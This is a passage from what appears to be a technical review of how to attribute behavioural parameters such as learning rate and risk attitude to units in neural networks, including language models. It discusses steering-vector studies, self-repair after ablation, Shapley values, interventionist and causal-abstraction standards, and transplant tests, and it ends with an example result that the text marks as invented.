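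Averaging over gains and losses creates a less obvious problem, because it can hide changes in ρ. Raising ρ makes an 80% chance of winning $4,000 more attractive, but it also makes an 80% chance of losing $4,000 worse. If the intact agent has λ = 1 and no bias, its probabilities of taking the gamble in the gain and loss versions always add up to 100%. A rise in ρ that lifts one from 40 to 60% therefore lowers the other from 60 to 40%, and the average stays at 50%. Any change in probability weighting that applies equally to gains and losses cancels in the same way. As a result, the search for the best layer tends to miss changes in ρ and favour vectors that pull the model toward gambling in general, or toward whichever answer label the gamble has.

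The table lists predictions that would separate these explanations, with a choice between two sure amounts as an additional check.

| Effect of positive steering | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses | After swapping the labels | Sure $100 or sure $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ or the probability weights rise | More often | Less often | No change in the effect | No change |
| General pull toward gambling | More often | More often | No change in the effect | No change |
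| Pull toward label A, when A is the gamble | More often | More often | Effect reverses | Favours A |
| Choice consistency β falls | Closer to 50% | Closer to 50% | No change in the effect | More mistakes |

Steering may have changed the model's preference for a label rather than for risk, because a vector this close to the output can act almost directly on the choice between the letters A and B. In the published example prompt, A is the gamble. The group randomised the order of the options when collecting the 3,000 choices, but does not report doing so for the four test gambles. The smaller Gemma-2-2B picked the risky option every time, and steering had almost no effect on its choices. That could be extreme risk-seeking or a fixed preference for one label.

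Zhu and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-9B while it rated the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. The best layer was now 8 for the vectors from the 3,000 choices (instead of 39), 28 for those from the stated prices, and 2 for those from the word lists. Zhu and colleagues compare this to psychological evidence that perception comes before decision. But each layer has its own vector, so the two tasks used different directions as well as different layers.

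The two behavioural methods also disagreed on the direction at some layers. Their vectors had a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. If both methods captured the same risk attitude, their vectors at layer 1 should not be negatively correlated.

When the group steered the last layer during free writing, the tone of the model's moral judgments also changed. With positive steering, for example, the model called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense". A vector that makes everything seem less serious could lower risk ratings without affecting how the model values a gamble. Refitting the behavioural model to a longer list of gambles would help distinguish these effects.

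### A direction built from the model's own bets

Lee and colleagues used stricter controls, but they measured the share of its balance that each model bet rather than a fitted parameter. They ran Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the slot machine, which pays three times the bet with a 30% probability.

This share tends to rise as the balance shrinks, so the group first predicted it from the balance and the round number. They then computed the betting direction by subtracting the model's average activations in rounds with unusually small bets from those in rounds with unusually large ones. They excluded the 500 games they later used for testing.

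In preliminary runs, they looked for the six consecutive layers where steering had the largest effect. They then estimated that effect from fresh trials, which avoids the selection problem in the four-gamble test. They ran 200 trials per dose, with the same game states at every dose. Doses ran from −3 to +3, where one unit was 3% of the typical size of the activations.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
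|---|---|---|
| Adding the betting direction | Share bet rises by 0.046 per dose unit; 4.4 standard deviations above random directions | Share bet rises with dose; 4.0 standard deviations above random directions at the highest dose |
| Removing the betting direction | Share bet falls from 0.066 to 0.028 | Share bet falls from 0.211 to 0.159 |
| Removing the sparse-feature direction | Change of −0.003, not significant | Change of −0.019, not significant |
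| Removing the balance direction | Rise of 0.046 | Change of −0.006, not significant |

The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Lee and colleagues compared Gemma's betting direction with 20 random directions, but Llama's with only five. A random direction would beat five others by chance one time in six. Strong steering also produced replies with no readable bet. The researchers kept a steering strength only if at least 80% of replies were readable for Gemma, but only 50% for Llama. If unreadable replies were more common in states where the model would have bet little, excluding them would exaggerate the effect.

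The removal result is also hard to interpret, partly because the group set the component along the direction to zero instead of to its average. In Gemma, removing half of the component lowered the share bet to 0.026, slightly below the 0.028 for removing all of it. If a unit sets bet size in proportion to its activity, removing half should produce a smaller change than removing all of it. In Llama, removing half had about half the effect.

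The sparse-feature direction came from a model that predicted bet size from 200 sparse-autoencoder features. The model predicted unusually large bets somewhat better than chance, but adding the direction to Gemma's activations had no more effect than adding a random one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that reveals risk differs from the one that sets the bet. In their appendix, however, they predicted the same bets from Gemma's raw activations, and the resulting direction did change them. The bets rose from a share of 0.034 at dose −2 to 0.206 at +3. This run had no random directions for comparison, but it suggests the narrower conclusion that the problem was the sparse features, not prediction in general.

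The betting direction does not seem to represent a general risk attitude. Adding Gemma's slot-machine direction lowered the rate of risky choices in the investment task, and a direction built from risky investments lowered Gemma's slot-machine bets. The researchers had predicted both reversals from the angles between the directions. Seven of ten such predictions within and across tasks held, one fewer than the pass mark they had set beforehand. In Llama, the directions built from the investment task and a third game, a wheel of fortune, moved behaviour in those games the wrong way.

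In a separate Gemma run, the direction raised bets more after a loss than after a win, so it may partly control how the model reacts to losses. A static measure of risk attitude would miss this.

The usual utility model can't turn these bets into a value of ρ. A bet of size x wins 2x with a 30% chance and loses x otherwise, so its value is

x^ρ · (w(0.3)·2^ρ − λ·w(0.7))

The term in brackets does not depend on x, so the agent should bet as much as it can if the term is positive and nothing if it is negative. Moderate bets must therefore come from choice noise or from something the model leaves out, such as a habit or a target balance. To refit ρ, an experimenter should apply the betting direction while the network chooses from a list of gambles.

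### The experiments compared

| Study | Perturbation | Measure | Utility parameters refitted? | Main controls | Off-target checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Emotion vectors or emotional prompts | Choices between gambles and sure amounts; coin flips with losses | Yes: ρ, weighting and λ | No steering, several strengths, several emotions | Rationality axioms; other kinds of decision |
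| Zhu and colleagues | Vectors fitted to choices or stated prices | Four choices; 150 risk ratings; free text | No | Word-based vectors; both signs | Ratings and text, presented as transfer |
| Lee and colleagues | Adding or removing a betting direction | Share of the balance bet | No | Random, balance and sparse-feature directions; fresh trials | Unreadable replies; two other games |

No experiment in the table combines a refit with random directions, but existing methods would allow it. Gemma-2-9B is the obvious model to start with, because two groups have already built directions for it. An experimenter could add the betting direction, the vector from the 3,000 choices and at least 20 random directions while Gemma chooses from the same list of gambles. The list would need widely spaced sure amounts, some gambles with two non-zero prizes, matching gains and losses, and both orders of the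 answer labels. A joint fit with condition effects on ρ, λ, the weighting parameters, β and the bias b could show whether either direction changes risk attitude or only makes Gemma more willing to gamble.

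## Compensation by other units

If a refit finds no change in α after an ablation, the network can keep α steady without that unit, but the unit may still have helped set α before the ablation. Suppose units A and B can each hold α at 0.3 alone. Removing either one leaves α at 0.3, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. Each single ablation has exactly zero effect, so no amount of data from single ablations would reveal either unit's role, whereas enough data could reveal the tiny effect of each gate in the network with 100 gates.

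Three processes can hide a unit's contribution:

- Redundancy: A and B are both active all the time, and later layers need only one of them, for example because they use the larger of the two signals.
- Immediate self-repair: removing A changes what B does within the same forward pass, the single run from input to output.
- Later adaptation: α falls at first and recovers over the following trials, or during retraining.

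A network can adapt even when its weights are frozen. The LSTM trained by Wang and colleagues raised its α when payoffs became volatile. If an ablation lowers α, the value estimates lag behind the payoffs and prediction errors stay large, much as they would in a volatile task. The remaining units might then raise α again. If this takes 20 trials of a 500-trial run, a single fit to the whole run will return an α close to 0.3.

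### Self-repair in language models

The best-documented case of compensation is in GPT-2 Small, when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads (components that carry information between words) that help produce the answer "Mary", and eight backup heads that compensate when the main three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation. In the intact model, "Mary" scored 2.57 higher than "John", and removing the three main heads lowered this margin only to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

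In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They used resample ablation on one layer at a time and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. The total effect is how much that score changes after the ablation, when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

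Later layers compensated in two ways. When the group ablated one attention layer, another increased its contribution, which they named the hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which process each word position separately, normally lower the score of the most likely word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, the random removal of units during training, so something else must be able to cause compensation. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused networks to learn it.

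Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

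Some of this repair didn't depend on any other unit. Before producing its output, the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair. In a bandit network with the same step, the enlargement might raise the refitted β.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons, but these differed between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair for more than 16% of the words they examined. A search for the unit that compensates for a loss of α might therefore find different units in different bandit tasks. None of these experiments fitted a behavioural model, so the 70% and 30% figures can't be applied to α or ρ.

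### Reserve units and counterweights

Later layers also oppose earlier ones in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the activations. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

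When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. Removing a layer's output therefore also removes the opposition to it, which makes the layer look less important than it is. The same process could weaken steering, because the next layer may cancel part of the added direction. But the pattern is absent in GPT-2, the family in which researchers first found backup heads, so it can't explain all self-repair.

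Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that other units were already counteracting the ablated unit and stop when it is ablated. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activity in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict at each step.

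The contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a reserve unit that switches on only when needed should contribute nothing until most of the signal is gone. In 52 of the 68, which the group calls counterweights, the contribution rose as the signal fell. Lines fitted to three steps explained between 65 and 91% of the variation in two further steps, depending on the model.

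The label "counterweight" also covers a unit that already helps a little and helps more after the ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small seem to behave this way, since their combined direct contribution was positive before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation for compensation was unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues' results don't settle whether one is enough, because they tested one main task, on units they selected for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

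In a perturb-and-refit test, the type of partner determines which experiment will reveal unit A's contribution. The table shows the fitted α when A is paired with each of three partners. In the last row, α would be 0.25 without either unit, A adds 0.2, and the counterweight subtracts three quarters of whatever A adds.

| A's partner | Intact | Remove A | Remove partner | Remove both | Remove A, hold partner at its intact output |
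|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant unit, always active | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Backup, silent until A is gone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Counterweight | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Removing both units reveals the redundant partner and the silent backup, but not the counterweight, because the result is the same as removing A alone. Removing only the counterweight reveals it, because α rises.

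### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

When two units can replace each other, ablating either one alone has little effect, so both seem unimportant. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, divide the credit between them. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applies the method to lesions by treating units as players and the system's performance with only some units intact as those units' joint earnings. In a perturb-and-refit test, the fitted α replaces performance.

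The calculation removes the units one after another, in every possible order, and averages the change that each unit's removal causes. With A and B there are two orders:

| Order of removal | Change in α when A goes | Change in α when B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | −0.2 |
| B, then A | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The values always add up to the effect of removing all the units, here −0.2. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit whose removal never changes anything gets zero.

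In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared the two methods on a 19-neuron network that played the video game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 alone hardly changed the score, but this neuron had the highest Shapley value.

Removing neuron 0, which produces the choice to do nothing, does no harm because it removes two connections with opposite effects. One excites the neuron, and the other runs from the neuron back to itself and inhibits it. Cutting only the self-inhibiting connection made the neuron so active that the agent mostly did nothing and the score dropped. Cutting the exciting connection as well restored the score.

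The main practical problem is the amount of computation. A network of 48 units has about 280 trillion possible combinations of removed units. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. For 48 units, that would mean collecting choices from up to 48,000 perturbed networks and refitting the parameters to each network's choices. In the example with A and B, 1,000 random orders would give each value a standard error of about 0.003, not counting errors in the refits.

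Many of these networks would also be too damaged to yield an α. Limiting the calculation to a short list of candidates avoids most of this damage, but the values then depend on the list. If B isn't on it, A's value is zero. If the list has A, B and a third unit that can also hold α at 0.3, each unit's value shrinks to −0.067.

Shapley values also don't show how units work together. Two independent units that each lower α by 0.1 get the same values as A and B. To distinguish these cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag take a pair's joint contribution and subtract what each unit contributes when the other is missing. For A and B this gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, which indicates redundancy because it is negative. For the independent units it gives 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

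*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out that a Shapley value is a single number for the whole performance and doesn't show when a unit contributes. A unit that raises α only when payoffs are volatile would get a small value in a mostly stable task. Calculating separate values for stable and volatile stretches would show whether a unit's contribution differs between them.

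### When sudden removal causes the change

The opposite error is to conclude that a unit controls α when removing it only disturbs other units. In a densely connected network, units may depend on steady input from units that have nothing to do with the target parameter. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one spot in the cortex with light produced mixed responses in more distant parts of the network. An effect on behaviour may therefore come from cells the experimenter did not target.

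Experiments on eye movements show that the timing of a test can change its result. Two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements through their own direct connections to the brainstem. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, uses these areas as an example of temporary and permanent lesions giving different results. Permanent damage to one area impairs eye movements only for a while, but damage to both causes lasting impairment. An experimenter who tested only right after the loss of one area would conclude that eye movements depend on it, but would conclude the opposite by testing only after recovery.

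The review *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, citing work by Otchy and colleagues (2015), warns that short-term and long-term perturbations may engage different compensating areas. It also describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. A separate group of previously quiet cells became active, but the animals lost their preference for that place. So a unit that becomes active after an ablation isn't necessarily restoring the original behaviour.

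If the fitted learning rate α drops to 0.1 after an ablation and returns to 0.3 within 20 trials, other units may have taken over the ablated unit's role. Or the unit may never have controlled α, and the network needed those trials to settle after the disturbance.

### What each remedy can show

Joint ablation tests whether α persists when a whole group of units is removed. Choosing the group is difficult because 48 units form 1,128 pairs. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by removing a known set of units and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining unit grows. In GPT-2 Small, this growth ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups. On four kinds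 of circuit, the growth tended to agree with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Freezing the downstream units shows how much α would change if they couldn't respond to the ablation. The experimenter replays the same choices and rewards to the intact network, records these units' outputs and inserts them into the ablated network. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads in this way, removing the main heads lowered the margin for "Mary" by a further 0.57. Freezing the normalisation step as well prevents the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe.

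Freezing can also distinguish compensation from disturbance. If other units compensate for the missing one, freezing them makes the drop in α larger or longer-lasting. If the ablation disturbs them instead, freezing them shrinks or removes the drop. The experimenter must leave unfrozen any units through which the target normally affects α, because otherwise a target that really controls α would seem to have no effect. Frozen outputs can form combinations that never occur in the intact network.

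Tracking α over trials answers when the change begins and how long it lasts. Rearranging the Rescorla–Wagner formula behind the phase portraits gives an estimate from a single reward on A, where L is again the log-odds of choosing A:

α = (change in L) / (β − L)

With β = 5 and L = 1.5, a rise to 2.55 means α = 0.3, and a rise to 1.85 means α = 0.1. Since the ablation may also change β, the experimenter should fit α and β together in short blocks of trials, pooled over many runs. Immediate self-repair keeps α at 0.3 from the first trial after the ablation, whereas with later adaptation α drops and then recovers.

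Retraining tests whether the network can learn to do without the unit. The experimenter holds the unit at zero, lets the optimiser change the other weights and refits α. The experimenter also gives a copy of the intact network the same amount of extra training, because training alone can shift α. If α returns to 0.3 in the ablated network, the remaining units can learn to set it, but the missing unit may still have set it in the original network. If rewards recover while α stays at 0.1, the network has probably learned another way to do the task.

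## What would count as a clean causal attribution

Suppose scaling down one unit lowers a network's refitted α from 0.3 to 0.1. Since α summarises the network's choices, "this unit controls α" can only mean that changing the unit alters those choices as changing α in the behavioural model would. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for such a claim, and some require much more evidence than others.

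### Surgical interventions

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, so the reading predicts storms, but moving the dial by hand doesn't cause a storm. Another example is a drug that does nothing by itself. Patients who receive it recover because of the placebo effect rather than the drug's action, so giving it to them doesn't count as an intervention.

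Woodward's definition has four conditions, and a perturb-and-refit test can violate any of them. Here X is the unit's activity and Y is the refitted α.

| Condition | How an experiment could break it |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone determines X | Steering adds to the unit's activity, which still depends on its usual inputs |
| The intervention doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X | Inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction also changes the rest of the layer |
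| The intervention has no cause that affects Y separately | The experimenter clamps the unit only when payoffs are volatile, and α is higher then anyway |
| Other causes of Y, outside the path through X, keep their values | The perturbed network plays an easier bandit than the intact one |

The size of an effect is the difference in Y between two settings of X, and it can depend on the background. In the earlier example of two redundant units, removing A has no effect on α while B works, but lowers α by 0.2 if B has already been removed. Both results are correct, so a causal claim should specify the task and the state of the other units.

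Under this account, a unit counts as a cause even if its effect is very small. In the network with 100 gates, each gate is a cause of α, but calling one of them "the learning-rate unit" would be misleading because changing it has almost no effect on α.

### Fat-handed interventions

Psychologists face a related problem when they try to manipulate a mental state, because therapy meant to reduce worry might also improve sleep. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes several variables at once, and soft if it shifts a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both, and that researchers have no conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold confounders fixed only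 for groups, and that group results don't support conclusions about individuals.

An experimenter can run a frozen network from the same state with and without the perturbation, which removes the difficulty with individuals. Fat-handedness remains, since even a perfect clamp on one unit can change several fitted parameters. For example, raising the forget gate of the earlier LSTM changed both α and β. This result still shows that the gate affects α, but it can't show whether slower learning reduces the network's rewards, because the change in β could also have affected them.

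The learning rate α can also be ambiguous as a cause. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates this problem with total cholesterol. Two people can have the same total with different mixtures of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. "Raising total cholesterol" therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, even in an experiment without confounding or random error. Similarly, a model with a single learning rate might return an α near 0.2 both for a network with α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1, which favors risky options, and for one with the two rates swapped, which avoids them.

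### How much of a change passes through the unit

A unit can meet Woodward's standard without being part of how the network normally adjusts α. Causal mediation analysis takes something that changes α in normal runs, such as payoffs becoming volatile, and measures how much of the change in α passes through the unit, which is called the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator researchers choose, and argues for standard evaluations to compare the kinds.

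Suppose the fitted learning rate α is 0.15 when payoffs are stable and 0.5 when they are volatile, so the total effect of volatility is 0.35. The experimenter first runs the network on stable payoffs but sets the unit to the activity it has under volatile ones. If α rises to 0.36, the indirect effect, through the unit, is 0.21, or 60% of the total. The experimenter then runs the network on volatile payoffs but holds the unit at its activity from the stable ones. If α reaches 0.29, the direct effect, which bypasses the unit, is 0.14.

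The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they don't have to. If later layers use the larger of two redundant signals, either unit can produce the whole rise alone, and each effect is then the full 0.35.

Mediation analysis doesn't identify what a unit encodes. A unit that mediates 60% of the effect might encode the learning rate α itself, or an estimate of volatility from which later layers compute α.

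### Swapping states and swapping variables

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more complex system. Here the simple model is the behavioural model, in which volatility affects the learning rate α, the reward and α affect the value V, and V affects the choice. For the description to be correct, an intervention in the network must have the same result as the matching intervention in the model.

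The usual test is the kind of swap described earlier, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an interchange intervention. Researchers check whether the network's output changes as the simple model predicts. Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how close the match is by how accurately the simple model predicts the results of many such swaps.

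An ordinary Rescorla–Wagner model has a constant α, so swapping α between runs changes nothing. The model must therefore let α vary between runs. The test must also identify which parts of the network represent α. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a model can agree under every matching intervention without revealing where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own block of the network's components. If α and V have separate blocks, swapping α's block between runs should leave the learned values unchanged.

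The blocks can be directions in activation space instead of groups of whole neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The hypothesis was that it first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers found no group of neurons that held these intermediate answers, but after rotating the activation space they found directions that did.

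### When almost any network fits

If researchers may rotate the activation space before looking for a variable, they could also allow more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the mapping is unrestricted. The main assumptions are that every hidden layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm.

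A layer that keeps all inputs distinct still contains the whole input in some form, so after a swap, a sufficiently powerful mapping can compute the algorithm's answer itself and select a hidden state that produces it. Researchers then attribute the mapping's computation to the network.

In practice, the group needed only a flexible trained mapping. They tested Pythia language models on the task from the research on backup heads, which is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Swaps produced the predicted name in 100% of tests, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

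The same could happen with a learning rate. Alver and Precup's recurrent agents seemed to have no internal learning rate. If the choices of such an agent happened to match the behavioural model, an unrestricted mapping could still find an "α" inside it, and swapping that variable would shift its choices as predicted.

One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout. But they concede that this result doesn't formally justify preferring linear mappings. The restriction is also risky for bandit agents, which are often small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment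 in which such networks stored sequences in a form that no linear mapping captures.

Testing for generalisation is a better safeguard. The flexible mapping failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives someone control over its output. But they deny that every such match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who learns to compare pairs of faces by a general rule should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Likewise, a learning-rate unit found in one bandit task should still set α in a bandit task with different payoffs.

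They also list three criteria for saying that something represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. A unit that represents α could be wrong if its activity stayed the same when payoffs went from stable to volatile, so that the network learned too slowly.

Limiting the mapping to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear mapping can create a "parasite feature" by joining a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output, even though the network itself doesn't connect them. In Pythia-1B, they found a mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the model favoured a singular or a plural verb, although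 English has no such rule.

They found a more plausible candidate in Llama 3.1 8B, where a similar mapping seemed to control the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Removing the plane containing both directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model hardly needs the plane for addition, although they note that other components might have compensated for its loss. Checking for abnormal activations might not reveal a parasite feature, because both directions can be active in normal runs.

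### A graded standard

Researchers make claims of different strengths about units, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The unit affects behaviour | In new runs, perturbing it changes choices more than perturbing matched control units | Control units have similar effects |
| The unit shifts α | α moves in the direction predicted in advance, both up and down, and further at higher doses; the behavioural model still fits the perturbed choices | α falls whichever way the unit moves, or the model no longer fits |
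| The unit shifts α selectively | All other fitted parameters pass equivalence tests, in the original task and a held-out one | β or the tendency to repeat choices changes by more than the margin |
| The unit carries α's value | Its activity follows α in intact runs; swapping it gives the recipient the donor's α, including in a held-out task; joint ablations reveal whether other units share the role | α moves only partway, or swaps work only in the original task |

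Each claim also requires the evidence for the claims above it, but a swap of the LSTM's forget gate could complicate this by giving the recipient the donor's α while also changing β. The gate would then carry a quantity that affects both parameters, so "the unit carries α's value" would be an incomplete description.

A negative result needs joint ablations at every level, and a refit can show selectivity only for the parameters that the behavioural model includes.

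In the best held-out task, the rival explanations make different predictions. Suppose a unit's activity and α both rise with volatility. The experimenter could keep the payoffs stable but make individual rewards noisier. A good learner should then lower α, because each outcome is less informative. If the network does this, the activity of a unit that carries α should change, whereas that of a unit that carries only volatility should not.

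### The transplant test

The strongest single test is to copy the candidate units' activity from an agent with α = 0.1 into an agent with α = 0.3. If those units control the learning rate, the recipient's refitted α should fall to 0.1 while its β stays the same. Copying in the opposite direction should raise α from 0.1 to 0.3.

The two agents can be the same network under different payoffs, or two copies of a network fine-tuned on different tasks. If the agents were trained separately, the experimenter should use a simple mapping between their activations and fit it on another task, so that the mapping itself doesn't produce the result.

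Donors with other learning rates make the test more demanding. The experimenter plots the recipient's refitted α against the donor's. The slope is 1 if the candidate carries the whole value, 0.5 if it carries half and 0 if it carries none. A transplant from another agent with the recipient's own α of 0.3 should change nothing, so any change measures the disturbance caused by the procedure. An ablation can lower α through damage, but damage is unlikely to reproduce the α values of several donors, including some higher than the recipient's.

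The test can still mislead if the candidate unit carries the learned value V. Suppose donor and recipient both receive rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the donor's V goes from 0.10 to 0.19 to 0.171. Copying V into the recipient on every trial makes its choices match those of a learner with α = 0.1, even though its learning rate hasn't changed. A donor with a different reward history avoids this problem. If the donor received 0, 0 and 1, its V after two trials is 0. After two rewards, a recipient with the donor's V would be indifferent between the options, whereas one with the donor's α would have V = 0.19 and prefer the rewarded option. Similarly, when testing a unit that might carry ρ, the donor should be given a different gamble from the recipient.

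Parasite features are harder to detect. The earlier swap between fast and slow runs, for example, used a line halfway between a direction that doesn't affect later layers and one that is normally inactive. Suppose units elsewhere in the network set α to 0.3 in the fast agent and 0.1 in the slow one, and each unit of activity along the inactive direction would change α by 0.2. A transplant along the halfway line then moves the fast agent's activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which lowers its α to 0.1. The reverse transplant raises the slow agent's α to 0.3. If activity along the first direction rises in proportion to α, a transplant from any other donor will also give the recipient that donor's α.

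Ablation along the same line is also misleading, because it moves α to 0.2 in both agents, as if the difference between them came from that line. Copying the activity along both directions at once shows that it didn't. The fast agent's activations become (−1, 0), the slow agent's normal state, but its α stays at 0.3. This is why Sutter and colleagues removed the whole plane in their addition experiment. In a real network, the experimenter can copy progressively larger parts of the layer, leaving out the components that carry V. If copying a single direction shifts α but copying a larger part that includes it doesn't, the network probably doesn't set α through that direction.

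### An invented result, graded

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter predicts that scaling down one unit's update gate will lower α without changing β by more than 0.5. The standard errors are about 0.01 for α and 0.15 for β. The last column compares how often the fitted model predicts the network's choices with how often it predicts choices simulated from the model itself.

| Condition | α | β | Choices predicted (network / simulated) |
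|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.30 | 5.0 | 79% / 80% |
| Candidate gate × 2/3 | 0.22 | 4.4 | 76% / 76% |
| Candidate gate × 1/3 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 71% / 72% |
| Candidate gate × 4/3 | 0.37 | 4.5 | 77% / 78% |
| 20 matched control gates × 1/3, one at a time | 0.28 to 0.31 | 4.4 to 4.9 | 76% / 77% on average |
| Transplant from an agent with α = 0.1 | 0.17 | 4.4 | 75% / 76% |
| Transplant from another agent with α = 0.3 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 78% / 79% |
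| Candidate and three partners × 1/3 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 69% / 70% |
| New bandit, intact | 0.25 | 4.2 | 74% / 75% |
| New bandit, candidate gate × 1/3 | 0.13 | 3.3 | 68% / 69% |

The claim that the unit affects behaviour still holds, because no control gate has a comparable effect. The claim that it shifts α also holds, because α rises and falls with dose as predicted while the model continues to fit. The fall in α also isn't a by-product of the fall in β. With the gate at one third, the log-odds of choosing a rewarded option are 0.5 after one reward and 2.8 after ten. A change in β alone that gave 0.5 after one reward would give only 1.6 after ten, and a change in α alone would give 3.3.

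The claim of selectivity fails because scaling the gate to one third lowers β by 1.4 (90% confidence interval about 1.05 to 1.75), far more than the margin of 0.5. But the unit probably doesn't set β, because β falls whether the gate is scaled down or up. Part of the drop may come from general damage, since scaling the control gates also lowers β. The transplant results are inconclusive. The recipient's β is 0.4 lower with the α = 0.1 donor than with the α = 0.3 donor, but the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.75, which includes the margin of 0.5.

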